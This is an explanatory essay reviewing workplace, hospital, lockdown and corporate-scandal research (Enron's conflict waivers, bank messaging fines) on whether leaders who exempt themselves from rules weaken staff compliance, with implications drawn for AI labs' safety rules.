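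The second study was much larger, with 4,430 employees from organisations across the United States and 831 of their supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*. Legitimacy and shared values again predicted all three behaviours, and legitimacy seemed to matter somewhat more. But this time the risk of detection also predicted all three, and the penalty for being caught had a small effect on compliance and rule-breaking.

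Tyler and Blader compared the two approaches as wholes and found that self-regulation had more influence on deference and rule-breaking. Command-and-control had more influence on ordinary compliance, which they had not expected. If an AI lab's leaders lose legitimacy by exempting themselves, monitoring may therefore keep routine compliance up, and access logs and approval records may look normal while the work that nobody checks gets worse.

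Tyler also cites an estimate from the earlier workplace study that incentives account for about 10% of the variance in behaviour between employees. He takes this as a sign that command-and-control has limited power. But a threat that deters everyone equally can't explain differences between people. If every engineer expects to be fired for copying model weights, fear may prevent many thefts and still account for almost none of the variance. In *Reducing corporate criminality*, Tyler (2014) concedes that nobody knows how much illegal conduct there would be if companies saw no risk of punishment.

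Tyler and Blader collected the supervisors' ratings because employees might exaggerate their own obedience, and Tyler has since described the ratings as validating the employees' answers. But supervisors can't see how employees behave when no one is watching, so their ratings are a poor measure of deference.

Another weakness is that some of the questions overlap. An employee who thinks disobeying a supervisor is seldom justified will also report following the supervisor's policies, so part of the correlation may come from asking nearly the same thing twice. The legitimacy question also measures loyalty to a boss more than to a rule. If the boss wants to launch a model without the required test, the employees who agree most strongly that disobedience is seldom justified may be the most willing to help.

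Tyler (2009), in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, quotes Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton's earlier argument that once people authorise someone to decide what is right in a situation, a duty to obey superior orders tends to replace ordinary moral principles. A leader's legitimacy therefore supports a safety rule only as long as the leader wants people to follow it.

Having a rule also seems to matter less than what managers do with it. In *Business codes and unethical behavior* (2009), having an ethics code alone explained very little of the unethical behaviour at work. The model explained 30.4% when it also included the code's content, how well and how often the company communicated it, and how far senior and local managers had embedded it in the organisation. That figure covers all these factors together, so it doesn't show how much depends on senior leaders alone.

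### Does uneven application weaken a rule?

Borry and colleagues tested consistency more directly. They asked 150 public works managers in the south-eastern United States to imagine that an employee had broken a lateness rule, which required suspension without pay for anyone with four unexcused late arrivals in a pay period. The managers then chose whether to follow the rule. The researchers varied whether the rule was written down and whether the organisation applied it consistently.

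Overall, 81% of the managers followed the rule when the organisation applied it consistently, compared with 57% when it did not.

| | Applied inconsistently | Applied consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten rule | 34% followed it | 66% followed it |
| Written rule | 81% followed it | 97% followed it |

Safety frameworks are written, so the lower row is the better guide for a lab. Inconsistency reduced compliance with the written rule by 16 percentage points, compared with 32 for the unwritten rule, although the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant. Most managers followed the written rule even when others escaped it, but the share who broke it rose from 3% to 19%. That increase would be serious for a rule that protects model weights. The exact ratio is unreliable because, if the four groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent roughly one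 manager and seven managers.

Following the rule also meant suspending an employee, so the experiment is stronger evidence about whether managers will punish others than about whether they will comply themselves. It suggests that a compliance officer who has seen vice-presidents skip tests without punishment will be less willing to discipline an engineer for the same thing. It doesn't show that the engineer will skip more tests, and it measured only what the managers said they would do.

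Borry and colleagues also surveyed all 1,027 employees of a town and a mental health department and got 713 usable responses. Employees who thought their workplace applied its rules consistently had better attitudes to following rules, but the association was small. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived consistency went with a rise of 0.147 standard deviations in those attitudes. The whole model, which included gender, supervisory status and whether rules were written, explained only 7.2% of the variance. Consistency went with better attitudes only where employees reported that many or all of the rules were written, perhaps because people can't easily tell whether someone is applying an unwritten rule evenly.

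The researchers explain these results differently from Tyler. When people are unsure how to behave, they look at what others like them are doing, and if they see a rule applied unevenly, they conclude that bending it is acceptable. On this account, an exception could spread through a lab even if staff still respected its leaders. A popular founder who skips the logs might do more harm this way than an unpopular one, because more people would want to copy her.

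### Does fairness cause compliance?

Apart from the lateness experiment, all this workplace evidence is correlational, and most of it is self-reported. In 2017, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep raised the same problem with research on the police. They accepted that people who think the police treat them fairly also tend to see the police as legitimate and obey the law, but argued that nobody had shown that the fair treatment causes the obedience. Something else might cause both. Similarly, a conscientious employee might follow the rules and think well of her employer, whatever its procedures.

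Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have the same problem. Jason Colquitt and colleagues pooled 183 studies of fairness at work in 2001 and found that employees who thought procedures were fair were also more committed to their employers. In 2019 Glenn Walters and Colin Bolger combined studies of legal authorities and found that people who saw them as legitimate tended to comply more. These results make it unlikely that the associations are due to chance, but because they are averages of correlations, they can't establish what causes commitment or compliance.

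Following the same people over time gives somewhat better evidence. In his best-known study, Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and 804 of them again a year later, so he could compare changes in their views of legal authorities with changes in their behaviour. He concluded that legitimacy increased compliance. This design makes fixed differences in personality a less likely explanation, but something else in a person's life could still have changed both their views and their behaviour.

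Experiments can answer the question more clearly, but the results so far are mixed. Rorie and colleagues cite a randomised trial of traffic stops in Queensland, Australia, as support for the theory. Police used a script designed to make the stops fairer, and drivers who heard it then gave more favourable answers in a questionnaire. The trial did not track whether they later broke the law.

In a trial published in 2022, David Weisburd and colleagues trained police officers in procedural justice for 40 hours and assigned them to some of 120 high-crime places in three American cities. Recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the other places, and the trained officers treated people more respectfully. But residents did not see the police as significantly more legitimate or fairer. The result supports fair procedures but casts doubt on Tyler's explanation of why they work, because crime fell without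 the change in belief that was supposed to reduce it.

In a study of companies, Rorie and colleagues gave business professionals invented scenarios and asked how willing they would be to break environmental law. Fairness and legitimacy mattered only when managers had direct contact with the regulator. If the same is true inside a lab, an engineer may care little if a chief executive he never deals with takes an exemption, but a great deal if his own manager does.

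Tyler argued in 2017 that the evidence was strong enough to justify changes in policing. He had made part of that case in his 2009 lecture, objecting that researchers usually ask only whether punishment has any effect and rarely compare it with the effect of people's values. When he made that comparison, legitimacy and moral values predicted compliance better than the perceived risk of punishment. He also cited tax experiments from the 1960s, in which appeals to values increased compliance more than threats did.

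This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to rely on punishment instead, but a weaker one to Nagin and Telep. Tyler's comparison was itself correlational. The tax experiments do show cause and effect, but they tested appeals to conscience and did not vary the fairness of the tax office's procedures. A company has other reasons to treat its staff fairly, so it need not wait for this dispute to be settled. An investigator who wants to claim that a leader's exemption *caused* a fall in compliance needs stronger evidence, such as compliance records from before and after the staff learned of the exemption.

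### What carries over to an AI lab

AI researchers earn much more than the employees in these studies and can find new jobs more easily, and many chose their work because they care about its effects on the world. The link between legitimacy and rule-following probably also holds for highly paid staff, because Tyler and Blader found similar results for white-collar and blue-collar workers in their national sample. High pay does give staff more to lose if they are caught breaking rules, which should strengthen compliance with rules that the lab monitors. But staff paid largely in company shares also have a reason to welcome a launch that skips a test.

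A researcher who loses faith in a lab's leadership can move to a rival instead of staying and cutting corners. If the most careful people leave first, the lab's compliance may fall even though no individual has become less careful. A survey of the remaining employees would miss this problem and might show that they are quite content with the leaders.

The effect of caring about the mission is harder to predict. An engineer who joined a lab to prevent catastrophes has her own reason to finish a dangerous-capability test, and that reason may outlast her respect for the chief executive. A colleague who joined to build the most powerful model first may take the chief executive's exception as permission to skip the test.

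Even a committed engineer has to take some rules on trust. She can see why a bioweapons test matters, but perhaps not why the security team forbids a particular software tool or wants every session logged. She follows such rules mainly because she thinks the people who made them have the right to do so and have good reasons. If self-exemption damages compliance at a lab, the damage would probably show first with these rules. Borry and colleagues asked employees in a survey whether they would find a way around a rule they thought was pointless, and an executive who ignores a rule gives her staff a reason to think it is pointless.

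Tyler worries that surveillance signals distrust and weakens people's own motives for following rules, and the Institute for Public Relations concludes that managers should reduce or eliminate it. An AI lab should be wary of that advice, because these studies estimate how employees behave on average, and a single thief can take the model weights. Tyler accepts that monitoring can work if a company spends enough on it, and a lab has good reason to do so for its most dangerous systems. Staff have less reason to take monitoring as an insult if it also covers the chief executive.

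## What happens to compliance when leaders break their own rules

Most research on fair procedures measures how employees see their company's rules, not what they do after a leader breaks one. Other researchers have studied the effects of leaders' rule-breaking more directly, in offices, laboratories and hospitals and during Britain's first Covid lockdown. They have shown fairly clearly that people trust leaders less when the leaders' conduct doesn't match their rules. There is less evidence that people then break the rules themselves, and some evidence against it.

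### Surveys of words and deeds

Behavioural integrity is the degree to which followers see a leader's words and deeds as matching. The management researcher Tony Simons deliberately left morality out of the definition. A boss who keeps a promise to be ruthless scores well, and so might a chief executive who openly tells her staff that a logging rule doesn't apply to her. Her staff may think this unfair, but she hasn't misled them. She would score badly if she told everyone to log their sessions and they found that she had quietly switched off her own logs.

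*How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers* (Simons, Leroy and colleagues, 2015) combined 35 samples of employees to calculate how strongly a leader's behavioural integrity correlated with four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average correlation | Likely range across workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the leader | 0.78 | 0.52 and above |
| Emotional commitment to the organisation | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
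| Performance of assigned work | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| Voluntary extra help, or "citizenship" | 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.32 |

A correlation of 0.78 is very high for research of this kind, while one of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the differences in performance between employees. The range for assigned work extends almost to zero, so in some workplaces a leader's integrity may barely affect how well people do their jobs.

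None of the four outcomes is obedience to rules. Simons and colleagues also focused on direct supervisors, and they excluded studies of a single broken promise because they wanted to measure a leader's general pattern. Their results are therefore better evidence about a manager who habitually ignores the rules than about a chief executive who once launches a model without the required tests.

The figure for trust is probably inflated, because the same employee usually rates both the leader and the outcome. Someone who has missed a promotion may report that her boss breaks promises and that she doesn't trust him, when both answers come from her disappointment. The two questions also overlap in meaning, as Simons and colleagues suggest, because believing that a leader's word is reliable is a large part of trusting the leader. And most of the studies took all their measurements at one time,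 so they can't show whether the broken promises or the distrust came first.

Simons has proposed that integrity also works by making it clear what a leader wants. If a chief executive insists on a test and then skips it, an engineer may not know whether the test still matters. The combined data fit this idea, since the direct link between integrity and performance in the statistical model was 0.27, about three times as strong as the route through trust and commitment. But nobody had measured clarity, so something else could explain the direct link. If Simons is right, a lab could undo part of the damage by telling staff whether the rule is still in force.

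In *When Leaders Fail to "Walk the Talk"*, Greenbaum, Mawritz and colleagues (2015) surveyed 312 employees about hypocrisy and the intention to quit, including whether they wished their supervisor "would practice what he/she preached". According to Fradera (2012), in *Driven away by hypocrisy*, employees who saw more hypocrisy were keener to leave, even after the researchers allowed for trust in the supervisor and broken promises about the job. Supervisors who undermined their staff, such as by talking badly about them behind their backs, made them want to quit only if there was a strong expectation that people would treat each other with respect.

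Controlling for trust removes some of the same-rater problem because it filters out part of any general dislike of the boss. Greenbaum and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 202 people read invented scenarios, with results that broadly matched the survey's. But wanting to leave isn't the same as leaving, and neither is a breach of the rules. Still, the same bad conduct seemed to do more harm in the survey when it contradicted a standard that people had been told to keep. Labs that advertise their safety commitments to recruits may be especially vulnerable to this harm.

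### Experiments on resentment

Psychological reactance is resistance to a felt loss of freedom. In a study from the 1970s, graffiti in library toilets increased after researchers put up signs from university security officials banning it. Rees, Smith and Soderberg (2024) argue in *Psychological Reactance to Leader Moral Hypocrisy* that hypocritical leaders provoke the same response. Leaders who break their own rules lose the moral authority to appeal to their staff's values and have only rank to rely on. Their requests to behave well then feel like coercion, and some people respond by behaving worse.

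They tested this in three experiments and a survey. In the experiments, participants imagined working in an electronics shop under a manager called Chris. In the hypocritical version, Chris sells an elderly woman a more expensive tablet than she needs to earn more commission, then calls a staff meeting to urge honesty and warn against taking used display products home. In the ethical version, Chris gives the same speech after giving up commission to sell her a cheaper, more suitable tablet.

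One experiment with 205 business students varied Chris's conduct and his speech separately, so some students met a Chris who cheated the customer but talked only about shop displays. When Chris had cheated, the speech about honesty increased reactance. The students also rated how likely they would be to take used products if the manager didn't know. The researchers could trace only a 0.08-point increase in that likelihood, on a seven-point scale, to reactance.

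Another experiment, with 233 students, compared the hypocritical Chris with the ethical one and with a neutral manager who just gave customers the facts. Reactance was 1.76 points higher under the hypocrite than under the ethical manager, again on a seven-point scale. This difference accounted for a 0.63-point increase in willingness to steal. The corresponding increase relative to the neutral manager was 0.28 points. Both estimates are imprecise, and the larger could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 1.21.

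The figures are far apart because 0.08 measures what preaching adds when a manager already misbehaves, while 0.63 measures what misbehaving adds when a manager already preaches. The second is closer to the situation at a lab, where the rule exists and the open question is whether the leader keeps it. But the match is imperfect because Chris cheated a customer and then preached about shoplifting, rather than exempting himself from the rule he was announcing.

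Trust and liking also fell sharply under the hypocritical Chris, but neither explained the willingness to steal once the analysis included reactance. Rees and colleagues conclude that followers lose faith in a hypocrite and also actively resist. Their questionnaire weakens this conclusion, because two of its seven questions about reactance asked how reasonable and how legitimate the manager's leadership style was. People who scored high may have felt coerced, or they may just have thought that Chris had no right to lecture them. If they thought the latter, the experiment is evidence that a loss of perceived legitimacy makes people more willing to break rules, which would support Tyler's theory.

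In the last experiment, 293 adults recruited online again showed much more reactance to the hypocrite. They also saw him as relying more on power and coercion, and this perception explained about two-fifths of the difference in reactance. The researchers registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards, but they didn't ask these participants about stealing.

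### A survey that points both ways

Rees and colleagues surveyed 192 pairs of employees and their managers. Employees rated their manager's integrity and their own reactance. Managers rated how much they talked to staff about ethics and how often the employee did things like arriving late without permission or taking company property.

Employees rated their manager's integrity and managers reported employees' misconduct, which reduces the same-rater problem. The link was still clear. Managers reported more misconduct by employees who rated them lower on integrity, with a correlation of −0.39 between integrity and misconduct. Misconduct could also be the cause, if managers stop keeping promises to employees who misbehave.

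The results for hypocrisy itself are harder to interpret. As the theory predicts, talking about ethics was associated with more reactance when the manager had low integrity. But the overall pattern of misconduct doesn't fit the theory. The published coefficients imply roughly these levels of misconduct, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (daily), for managers well above or below average.

| | Manager says little about ethics | Manager says a lot about ethics |
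|---|---|---|
| Employee sees low integrity | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Employee sees high integrity | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The hypocrites are in the top right-hand cell. Their employees misbehaved about as little as those of the ethical managers, and much less than those of managers who neither kept the standards nor mentioned them. Reactance raised misconduct slightly among the hypocrites' staff, by about 0.12 points for each extra point of talk about ethics, but another effect lowered it by much more.

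Talking about ethics may help even when the speaker is a hypocrite, because staff at least learn what the rules are and that someone may be watching. Alternatively, since managers supplied both scores, those who overrate their own ethical guidance may also overrate their staff. The survey can't separate these explanations, but it gives us a reason not to assume that a lab would be better off if a leader who breaks a safety rule also stopped promoting it.

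### Dishonest leaders in the laboratory

In the shop experiments, people only imagined stealing. Giovanna d'Adda and colleagues (2017), in *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?*, gave participants real money and a real chance to cheat. They randomly assigned both groups and leaders, so the results can't be due to dishonest people choosing dishonest leaders. The groups competed, and members could raise their group's earnings by cheating, at a cost to everyone taken together.

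Groups cheated more when their leader made statements to the group and decided how to share out money. They cheated less when the leader had probably been honest in an earlier task. Leaders' decisions about money affected cheating more than their statements did.

This experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than any survey, but its leaders steered their groups mainly through words and rewards, and it did not test how followers react to seeing a leader break a rule. It suggests examining a lab's bonuses and promotions as well as its leader's own conduct. Staff may keep testing after a chief executive skips one test if she still rewards people who delay launches to finish theirs. But if she promotes only those who ship on time, staff may stop testing even though she completes every test herself.

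### Hand washing in a Chicago hospital

Hospital hygiene gives researchers a rare chance to watch people follow or ignore a safety rule at work. Lankford, Zembower and colleagues sent trained observers into a Chicago hospital before and after it moved to a new building (*Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene*, 2003). The observers recorded whether staff washed their hands on 721 occasions when guidelines required it, such as after touching a patient. The staff didn't know what the observers were studying.

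When a higher-ranking colleague in the room didn't wash, staff washed on 13% of occasions, compared with 39% the rest of the time. The researchers also compared each situation with entering a room alone, allowing for other influences. In the table, a figure below 1 means lower odds of washing than when alone.

| Who else was in the room | Odds of washing, compared with being alone | Plausible range |
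|---|---|---|
| A peer who washed | 1.1 | 0.6 to 2.3 |
| A senior colleague who washed | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| A peer who did not wash | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| A senior colleague who did not wash | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

Bad examples were associated with much less washing, but good examples made no detectable difference. If the same holds at a lab, leaders can lose a lot of compliance by breaking the rules but gain little by conspicuously following them. Peers have no authority to lose, so their effect looks more like copying than resentment of a hypocritical boss.

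However, nobody assigned the senior staff to wash or not, and on a rushed ward round everyone may skip the sink for lack of time rather than because they are copying someone. The observers also didn't record identities, so a few careless teams could have appeared repeatedly in the data. And example was far from the only influence on washing. Although the new building had a sink in every patient's room, washing fell from 53% of occasions to 23% after the move, perhaps because the hospital had removed the hallway sinks and the staff were busier and working in unfamiliar surroundings.

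*Infection control at an urban hospital in Manila, Philippines* reports that doctors and nurses thought attending physicians washed their hands least, with older consultants the worst, and that they saw these senior doctors as setting "an example" for others. This supports the idea that people notice when leaders break the rules, though the evidence is what staff said, not measured handwashing.

### After Dominic Cummings's lockdown journey

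On 22 May 2020, two British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, had driven 420 km to his family's estate during lockdown with his child and his wife, who had suspected Covid. Johnson defended him. Other officials had broken the rules too, but Cummings was the first who did not immediately apologize and resign.

In *The Cummings effect* (2020), Daisy Fancourt, Andrew Steptoe and Liam Wright analysed 220,755 responses that 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales gave to their ongoing survey between 24 April and 11 June. Confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic began to fall in England on 22 May and fell fastest around 25 May, when Cummings made a televised statement.

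Two comparisons make it likely that the scandal caused the fall. People in Scotland and Wales, who rated their own devolved governments, showed no similar drop in confidence. In England, confidence in the health service and in supplies of food and medicine held steady, so people had not simply become more pessimistic in general. Confidence in the government still hadn't recovered by mid-June. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) said that trust was already lower in England, and that the journey may have been a "last straw" rather than decisive in itself.

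The evidence that people broke more rules is much weaker. Fancourt and colleagues found that adherence had been falling before the story broke, and that the gap between England and the other two nations grew in the three weeks after it. But England had announced a gradual reopening on 10 May, while Scotland and Wales had kept their restrictions. That difference alone could have widened the gap. In a Nuffield Foundation update published around the time of the story, Fancourt said that compliance was still falling but "remains relatively high amongst most groups".

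*We asked people if they were breaking lockdown rules*, published in The Conversation, compares a survey of about 1,000 people taken three days before the story with a survey of another 200 taken five days after it. The share who said they had broken the rules because they disagreed with them rose from 4.2% to 9%. The increase is unlikely to be chance, but 9% of 200 is only about 18 people. The researchers acknowledge that people may have become more willing to admit old breaches, rather than committing new ones. That would still matter, because a rule weakens when people are no longer embarrassed to break it.

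For *Public compliance and COVID-19* (2020), Jackson, Bradford and colleagues questioned a panel of about 1,000 people in ten British cities in early June. Of the 96% who had heard about Cummings's journey, 84% thought it unjustified and 68% were angry about it. People who thought it was all right to bend the rules when they needed to complied less with social distancing, and this attitude was strongly associated with believing that people in power do the same. But people who were angry at Cummings complied more, even after the researchers allowed for other influences. He may have served as an "anti-role model", an example of how not to behave.

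Although 84% of respondents thought people in power bent the rules, only 16% agreed that they could do so themselves, and at least 90% said they usually kept their distance from friends, neighbours and other shoppers. These are self-reports from a single round of questions, so they can't show that anger made anyone more careful. But they show that a large majority can believe their leaders are cheating and still think the rules apply to them.

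Britain's official Covid inquiry reached a similarly limited conclusion in November 2025, about public confidence rather than compliance. Its chair, Heather Hallett, said that alleged rule-breaking by ministers and advisers had "undermined the confidence of the public", according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. Some of the wider research also gives reason not to treat confidence as a measure of compliance. *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic* notes early evidence that greater compliance was associated with trust and, in some cases, with mistrust, perhaps because people who doubt that their government will protect them take more care to protect themselves.

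### Why groups forgive their own leaders

Cummings was an unelected adviser whom many people had little reason to like. Staff at a frontier lab may admire their founder, own shares because of her and think of her as one of them. Research on groups suggests they would judge her less harshly than the public judged Cummings.

The psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed in 1958 that people earn "idiosyncrasy credit" by following their group's norms and being good at its work, and that this credit later lets them depart from the norms. In an experiment published in 1960, he placed a highly competent accomplice in groups of students working on a task. The accomplice broke the group's agreed procedures from the start in some groups and only later in others. He had more influence in the groups where he had followed the procedures first.

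On this view, a chief executive who has delayed profitable launches on safety grounds could make an exception for herself that a newcomer could not. But her credit reflects only how the group sees her, and has no bearing on whether the exception is safe. It may even be dangerous, because colleagues are least inclined to question the leader with the best record. She can also run out of credit, and a second unexplained exception should use up more of it than the first.

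In *A Double Standard When Group Members Behave Badly* (2013), Dominic Abrams and colleagues asked people to judge leaders and ordinary members who had broken the rules, some from the participant's own group and some from another. Participants were more lenient towards their own group's leader than towards an ordinary member or another group's leader who had behaved just as badly. The researchers called this "transgression credit". Hollander's credit depends on what a person has done for the group, but people seem to give leaders some transgression credit because of their position.

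These findings suggest that staff who see a leader exempt herself from a rule don't always resent it and stop complying. If they forgive her, they should show little reactance, and their trust in her may barely change. A survey showing that a lab's staff still trust their chief executive is therefore weak evidence that she has kept the rules.

Forgiving a leader doesn't mean people will keep following the rule, however. Neither Hollander nor Abrams and colleagues tested whether the group later followed the norm the leader had broken. Someone who thinks the founder did nothing very wrong has less reason to think it would be wrong to do the same, so leniency could remove the resentment but make people more likely to copy the founder.

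Research on "unethical pro-organizational behaviour" suggests that this risk is real. The term means misconduct intended to help the employer, such as hiding a product's faults from customers. Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Antecedents of Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior (UPB)*, combined 67 samples with 20,957 people and linked such behaviour to factors including employees' identification with their organisation, their identification with their supervisor and the leader's own misconduct on the company's behalf. Harun and Taib, in *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, combined twelve studies of 6,892 people and found a moderate correlation with unethical leadership, about 0.28. The correlation varied a great deal between studies, and there were some signs that weaker results had gone unpublished.

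That research fits company-wide departures from a safety commitment better than most work on hypocrisy does, because staff who help launch an untested model break the rule for the company's sake. The employees most likely to agree to help may be the loyal ones, whom a survey of employee commitment would count among the lab's strengths.

### When an exception should spread

Leaders' exceptions seem to affect staff through resentment, copying and confusion, so different exceptions can have different effects. No study has tested all the relevant conditions together, and none has tested them at an AI lab, so what follows is inference from the evidence above.

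Visibility comes first, because staff can't react to an exception they don't know about. The hospital staff were in the same room as the senior colleague, and almost everyone in Britain had heard of Cummings's journey. At a lab, rule-breaking would probably spread fastest among the people who see the exception or have to help with it. If a vice-president tells one team to skip a test, that team may start treating the test as optional while the rest of the company carries on as before. Secrecy postpones the wider reaction only until the exception comes out, and the concealment then gives staff another reason to distrust the leader.

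Whether the leader gained from the exception probably matters too. Chris cheated for commission, and Cummings appeared to take a liberty that other families had denied themselves. People would probably react less to an executive who breaks a rule to stop a dangerous model from running, especially if she reports it the same day. But the studies of hypocrisy tested mostly selfish or unexplained breaches, and none compared these with an exception that an independent board had approved. The Cummings case suggests that explaining afterwards is not enough. The prime minister said the journey fitted the exceptional circumstances, but most people still thought it was unjustified.

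When a leader breaks the rules, staff should be quickest to drop those that take their time or money and protect someone else. In the Chicago hospital, staff washed their hands 36% of the time after contact with a patient or another hazard, when washing also protected themselves, but only 9% of the time on entering the room, when it mainly protected the patient. Much of a lab's safety work also mainly protects other people. An engineer who finishes a tedious capability test protects strangers, delays her own project and gets little thanks. If she sees her boss skip the test and does the same, she gives up only a chore. By contrast, a leader who ignores a rule against sharing salaries with outsiders is unlikely to lead employees to publish their own.

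This may also explain why anger seemed to make people less careful in the shop experiments and more careful in the lockdown. Stealing a used display product is a way to get back at the company and its hypocritical manager, but breaking lockdown would have endangered neighbours and relatives who had done nothing wrong. An angry engineer should therefore keep following security rules if she believes they protect the public, but has a reason to be careless if she thinks they protect only the company's secrets.

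The result could also depend on how clear the rule is. Jackson and colleagues found that respect for the law predicted social distancing in early June, but not compliance with the simpler lockdown of April and May. They suggest that general motives like this matter more as rules become complicated. Labs' frameworks contain many words like "sufficiently" and "adequate", so staff often have to decide how strictly to read them, and a leader's loose reading gives them a model to follow. An open amendment should cause less confusion than a private exception, since staff can read the new rule.

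Staff who identify with a leader are more likely to copy her rule-breaking, and investigators are also most likely to miss it in these staff. Resentment of an executive's exemption shows up in complaints, exit interviews and surveys, but staff who admire her and copy her may leave no such evidence. To detect the copying, an auditor has to check the tests and logs directly.

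## Corporate cases and what they add to the studies

Official investigators have done this kind of direct checking at the energy company Enron, some of Wall Street's largest banks and NASA, with access to minutes, approval forms and private messages that survey researchers never see. Their findings support parts of the research on leaders' bad example. But in the worst cases, the exception itself caused most of the damage, whether or not anyone copied it.

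### Enron's waivers for its finance chief

Enron barred employees from owning a stake in any business that dealt with the company. The chief executive could allow an exception if the employee disclosed the stake in writing and the chief executive judged that it wouldn't harm Enron. In June 1999 the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, proposed to run a partnership, LJM1, that would trade with Enron, and the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, agreed. Enron needed Fastow to get it good terms, but as manager of the partnership he stood to earn more if Enron got bad ones.

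Lay also asked the board to approve his decision, which the code didn't require. U.S. Senate investigators thought the idea might have come from Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, where one accountant had summed up the plan as "Conflicts galore". The directors received the papers by fax three days before the meeting. They approved the partnership in an hour-long telephone call in which they also discussed a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. In October 1999 they let Fastow run a second and much larger partnership, LJM2, after a fuller discussion. A year later they approved a third, which never did any business.

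On paper, someone other than Fastow made the decision, so this was a waiver rather than a self-exemption. Two directors later denied that it was a waiver, telling the Senate that the board had "applied" the code, although all three proposals had explicitly asked the board to approve a waiver. Some companies have used the same argument to avoid the disclosure rule that followed Enron's collapse.

Enron's board adopted several controls to make the arrangement safe, and managers told the board about others. After the scandal broke, three Enron directors investigated and found that the controls had not worked (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002, *Report of Investigation*). The law professors Baird and Picker (2002), in *Enron*, reprint the chapter that explains why.

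| Promised control | What happened |
|---|---|
| The chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer would review every deal | Some deals apparently never reached them, and they gave the rest too little scrutiny |
| Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, would approve every deal | His signature is missing from many approval sheets |
| Staff would complete an approval sheet for every deal | The sheets came with boxes already ticked, and some deals closed before staff had finished the paperwork |
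| Nobody who reported to Fastow would negotiate against his partnerships | His subordinates negotiated for Enron in at least 13 deals |
| A board committee would review the deals every year | The reviews took ten to fifteen minutes and didn't cover the terms of the deals |
| Directors would check how much Fastow earned | They apparently didn't ask until October 2001, after newspapers had reported on the partnerships |

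Powers and Troubh considered the controls "a genuine effort" to protect the company. Winokur had chaired the committee that recommended LJM2 and took no part in judging the board. But the reviewers relied on one another. Skilling said he would sign if the accounting and risk chiefs had signed, and the accounting chief thought his main job was to check that the right people in the business units had signed. Directors were also reassured by Andersen's involvement. Andersen's partners discussed their concerns about the partnerships in February 2001, but there is no evidence that they raised them with the board's audit committee a week later. An AI lab's release form could fail in the same way if the safety team, the security team and the chief executive all signed it without looking at the test results.

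The directors also missed warnings that were easy to find. The sales document for LJM2 went out within two days of the board's vote. It advertised Fastow's inside knowledge of Enron and named two of his subordinates as managers, though neither had a waiver. According to the Senate investigators, no director remembered reading it, and one who received a copy threw it away.

Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships. More seriously, Enron used them to conceal losses, and it overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion over about a year. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, less than a month after it began correcting its accounts, although Powers and colleagues did not investigate what caused the bankruptcy.

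Five other employees also made money from the partnerships, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them had permission. Michael Kopper, who made at least $10 million, had taken an undisclosed stake in an earlier partnership in 1997, before Fastow had any waiver, so Fastow's exemption can't have prompted it. Fastow secretly offered stakes to several of the others. Experiments on resentment and copying don't test what happens when a leader recruits staff into breaking the rules.

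Refusing could hurt an employee's career. Enron's treasurer, Jeff McMahon, reported to Fastow and had to negotiate against him. According to McMahon's notes, he told Skilling in March 2000 that he was under pressure to agree to a bad deal and that resistance affected people's bonuses. Skilling remembers discussing only McMahon's pay. The investigators found no sign that Skilling acted, and McMahon soon moved to another job at Enron. His successor designed the next major deal with others from Fastow's group and shared in the profits from one of the partnerships. The episode fits d'Adda and colleagues' finding that leaders' decisions about money affect cheating more than their statements do.

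Andersen dismissed the directors' investigation as a "self-review" meant to shield the board, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Andersen had its own reputation to protect, because the investigators had criticised its audits. Fastow and Kopper declined to answer most of the investigators' questions, so their side is largely missing from the findings. But the Senate investigators, who did not answer to Enron's board, also found the controls badly designed and run, and they blamed the directors more heavily.

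### Supervisors who broke the messaging rule

American securities firms must keep their written business messages so that regulators can inspect them. JPMorgan therefore banned staff from doing business through personal texts or WhatsApp. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), the bank's securities arm admitted that employees often used them for business anyway from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The practice was common throughout the firm, and employees didn't hide it. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for enforcing the rule, broke it too.

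The SEC announced its $125 million penalty on 17 December 2021. On the same day the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC (2021), which regulates derivatives, imposed another $75 million for conduct going back to at least July 2015. Its investigators had learned of the texting from messages provided by a third party, some of which JPMorgan should have produced under subpoena. When they raised the matter, the bank said it knew the practice was widespread and longstanding. Nobody had enforced the rule, and if an executive officer was among those who knew of the breach, the case also resembles what the SEC calls an implicit waiver.

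On 27 September 2022 the SEC (2022) announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 other firms, including parts of Barclays, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. Supervisors and senior executives were again among those using the banned channels. The CFTC's penalties brought the total to more than $1.8 billion, according to the law firm Katten.

It is hard to tell whether the supervisors' example led other staff to break the rule. As in the Chicago hospital, senior and junior staff may have had the same reason to ignore it, since texting is quick and clients like it. So many firms had the same problem that the cause seems more likely to be convenience than the bad example of any one group of leaders.

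Even so, a supervisor who breaks this rule directly affects other people. When a managing director texts a trader about a deal, the trader must either reply on the banned channel or correct the boss. A supervisor who texts her own team is also unlikely to report them for texting. The same could happen at an AI lab whose executives ask for safety results over a private messaging app, because any engineer who replies there leaves no official record either.

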